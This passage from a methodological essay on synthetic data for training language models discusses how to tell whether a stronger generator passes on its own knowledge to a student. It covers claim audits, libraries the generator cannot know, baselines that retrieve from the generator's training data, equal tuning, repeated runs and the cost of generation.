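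The 13.1 points for rewriting were measured without a Rules student for comparison, so they combine the gain a simple program could have produced with the gain that required a language model. The figures also apply only to this library and its questions. For example, the same model gained little from rephrasing *Gray's Anatomy*.

### Counting claims that the source lacks

A claim audit checks the rewrites directly for facts that came from the generator, which comparing scores can only do indirectly. The auditor splits each rewrite into single claims and compares each claim with the source page. For example, the sentence "Maren designed the Halsund bridge, which opened in 1971" contains two claims, and the source page supports only the first.

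Some claims don't appear in the source but follow from it, such as Maren's age when she joined the road office. The audit should count these separately, because the student might have inferred them from the source without help. It should also record whether each added claim is true and whether any test question depends on it, since correct additions about bridges can't explain a better score on questions about novels.

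Language models can do much of this work. Yang and colleagues similarly used GPT-4 to grade their student model's summaries. It split each summary into claims, judged whether the article supported them, and marked which of the true ones mattered to the article's main message. Researchers could grade a generator's rewrites the same way, with people checking a sample of the judgements.

Even a low rate of additions can amount to a lot of text. In the hand-labelled sample of EntiGraph sentences from *Continually self-improving AI*, just under half were factual, and the articles supported 94.4% of those (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). So about 2.6% of all sentences made factual claims without support. If those sentences were of average length, they would make up about 12 million of the full corpus's 455 million tokens, or nine times the length of the library. Counting only the uncertainty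 in the support rate, the total could be anywhere from 3 million to 24 million tokens.

Less knowledge may have passed to the student than that total suggests, because many of the additions could be false, trivial or repeated. The audit also couldn't score the subjective half of the corpus.

To test whether the unsupported claims matter, an experimenter could delete them and train another student on what remains. Deleting text also shortens the corpus and may disturb its flow, so a comparison student should train on a copy that instead loses the same number of supported claims, chosen at random. If the student trained without the unsupported claims does worse than the comparison student, those claims were contributing to the score.

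An audit also has to check wording, because a generator that copied its source would add no unsupported facts. Yu and Xiong faced a similar problem in training their generator. Faithfulness was easy to improve early on, so they gave three times as much weight to the rewrites' usefulness to the student to keep training from favoring faithfulness alone. For EntiGraph, *Continually self-improving AI* reports that only 0.24% of eight-token sequences also appear in the source articles, compared with 0.51% for plain rephrasings. Low overlap and few unsupported facts together suggest that a generator is rewriting its source, but they don't rule out the transfer of habits or preferences, which even faithful paraphrases can carry.

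### Documents the generator cannot know

A generator can't add true facts from memory about a company that doesn't exist or an event that happened after its training ended. Using documents about such subjects therefore removes one source of distillation.

To rule out distillation, the source document has to be new to the generator as well as the student. *AutoDataBench* (2026) trains Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on English text published before 1931. The test covers 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, and also checks whether Talkie retains earlier ones. Talkie can't have learned the later facts in pretraining, but a modern generator can supply many of them. When it rewrites a source page, it could add a correct date that the page lacks, so a high score would not rule out distillation.

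If Talkie were the generator instead, it could rewrite a page about Maren but couldn't supply the year her bridge opened, unless its instruction tuning had introduced later facts. The comparison would still need a modern generator working from the same pages, and Talkie may misread pages about unfamiliar things.

Researchers can check a generator's prior knowledge by asking it the test questions without the documents. When Yang and colleagues did this for QuALITY, GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% and GPT-4 scored 51.3%. Both did much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but multiple-choice scores can't distinguish prior knowledge from good guesses based on the wording. Open-ended questions are better for this because a model without the relevant knowledge will almost always get them wrong.

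The most informative version would repeat the comparison between the Strong and Self students with two libraries of similar length and difficulty, one that the stronger model knows and one that it can't know:

$$\hat{K}_{\text{facts}}=(S_{\text{Strong}}-S_{\text{Self}})_{\text{known}}-(S_{\text{Strong}}-S_{\text{Self}})_{\text{new}}$$

If the stronger model's better rewriting helps equally with both libraries, it cancels out, leaving the benefit of the facts the model remembered. An advantage with the new library would have to come from better rewriting, or from skills, habits and general knowledge. For example, knowing that bridges often replace ferries could help a generator explain an invented bridge.

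A comparison of generators can be biased if one of them also wrote the test. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) compared GPT-4o with Llama-2-7B, the student itself, as the generator. It warns that GPT-4o may have written similar questions for the training text and the test. Removing the question-and-answer prompt lowered scores much more when GPT-4o was the generator than when Llama was, as we would expect if the questions were similar. When the training text consisted only of rephrasings, the student did about equally well with either generator. A model other than the generators being compared, or preferably people, should write the invented documents and the test questions.

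### Retrieving from the generator's training data

Even when a generator adds outside knowledge, the student may not have needed the generator to get it. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes images from captions, was trained on LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images. Whatever it learned about aircraft in training came from that collection, so one can search the collection for real pictures of aircraft instead of generating new ones.

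Geng and colleagues did both for five image-recognition tasks. They found real images by searching captions for category names or by comparing embeddings. They removed images that matched the test sets, then kept the 30% of real images and the 30% of synthetic images that best fitted their labels. Finally, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on either real or synthetic images, using the same number in each case.

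On a test of aircraft types, CLIP's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 synthetic images, and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. Each result averages at least three training runs, and the 14-point gap is much too large to be chance. Retrieved images matched or beat synthetic ones on all five tasks, even when synthetic images outnumbered the real ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to blurs and similar flaws in the synthetic images, and partly to wrong details, which matter for telling one aircraft from another.

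The comparison with retrieved images suggests that the generator was an inefficient way to pass on what was already in the collection. Without that comparison, the 3.8-point gain would have looked like evidence that a generator creates useful training data. However, Stable Diffusion worked from captions and had no source picture to rework, which is closer to writing from a topic than to rephrasing. The result is therefore a better guide to synthetic textbooks than to paraphrased web pages.

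Language-model studies don't routinely make this comparison, and the main rephrasing studies by Maini, Niklaus, Kim and their colleagues don't include it. The repetition baseline in Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining is similar because it trained on the generator's own corpus, but it repeated everything equally rather than selecting the documents most relevant to the test.

A language version would need a generator with public training data, such as OLMo. For each source page, the experimenter would search that data for documents on the same subject and train students on them instead of the rewrites. For the Maren page, the search might find the local history page that gives the bridge's opening date. If students learned as much from the retrieved documents as from the rewrites, the generator would have done little more than a search engine could. If they learned more from the rewrites, the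 rewrites' form or combination of facts must have added something. The search should exclude pages that contain test questions, as Geng and colleagues' search did for images. Most developers don't publish their training data, so nobody can run this test in full on their models.

### Tuning each student separately

Poor results from an untuned data recipe can easily be mistaken for the lack of a good teacher. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) trained a model on 15 documents and reached 78.9% accuracy with a paid teacher's text, but only 57.7% with self-generated text. The self-generated text was full of trivia, and its answers were long clauses that the model had trouble learning. After the researchers removed trivia and duplicates and reworked the answers, accuracy with self-generated text rose to 85.7%. Better data preparation can therefore improve accuracy by more than the apparent advantage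 of a teacher. The result doesn't show that the student was the better generator, since the teacher's text apparently didn't get the same treatment.

Training settings also affect the results. With shuffled rephrasings, Kim and colleagues got the best results when 75% of the training data was synthetic and the students made 16 passes over the real pages. For stitched rephrasings, the best values were 90% and 32 passes. Unless these two settings are tuned separately, adding rephrasings also changes how often the student sees the real pages, so a single comparison mixes the two effects. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on their original questions fell sharply when they added many more Wikipedia pages. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and the share of general text.

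Every student model should get the same amount of tuning, even if the students end up with different settings. The tuning should use questions that aren't in the final test, because otherwise the student with the most trials has an unfair advantage.

The token budget can also change how methods rank. On the SQuAD passages, Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a generator's text more effective in small amounts, but the text's variety collapsed as the amount grew. The gains levelled off, and simple prompts then did better. Even for the method they were criticizing, accuracy rose from 58.2% with 5 rewrites per passage to 70.7% with 27. Comparing students at several budgets shows whether one approach is better at all of them or only at the budget where the experiment stopped.

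### Repeated runs and the cost of generation

A student's score varies with the random seed used in training, the text the generator happened to write, and the answers sampled from the student. Han and colleagues had each student answer every question eight times, which reduces only the variation from sampling answers. Kim and colleagues trained three students per method in one of their comparisons. Ideally, each repeated training run would also use newly generated text.

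If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from run to run, the number of runs per student needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n\approx2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is half a point, for example, detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes about 3 runs per student, and detecting a difference of half a point takes about 16. Training six students at several token budgets would require hundreds of runs, so most laboratories could afford the full design only for small models.

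Matching tokens also hides the cost of producing them. Han and colleagues estimate the total computation as

$$C\approx2MD+6ND$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters in the generator, $N$ the number in the student and $D$ the number of synthetic tokens. The first term is for writing the text and the second for training on it. With 420 million tokens and an 8-billion-parameter student, a 70-billion-parameter generator brings the total to $7.9\times10^{19}$ operations. If the student writes its own text, the total is $2.7\times10^{19}$.

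The student could therefore write and train on twice as much of its own text, 840 million tokens, and still use less computation. If the log-linear trend from the QuALITY experiments holds, the extra text would add about 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the larger generator. The weaker generator would then be the more efficient choice for training one student, even if the 1.2-point gain is entirely real.

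The formula leaves out the compute used for reading the source document for every rewrite, for additional passes over the synthetic text, and for tuning. If the experimenters train the generator themselves, the total should also include the compute for that training. But a developer who trains many students on the same synthetic text generates it only once, so the larger generator accounts for a much smaller share of the compute per student.
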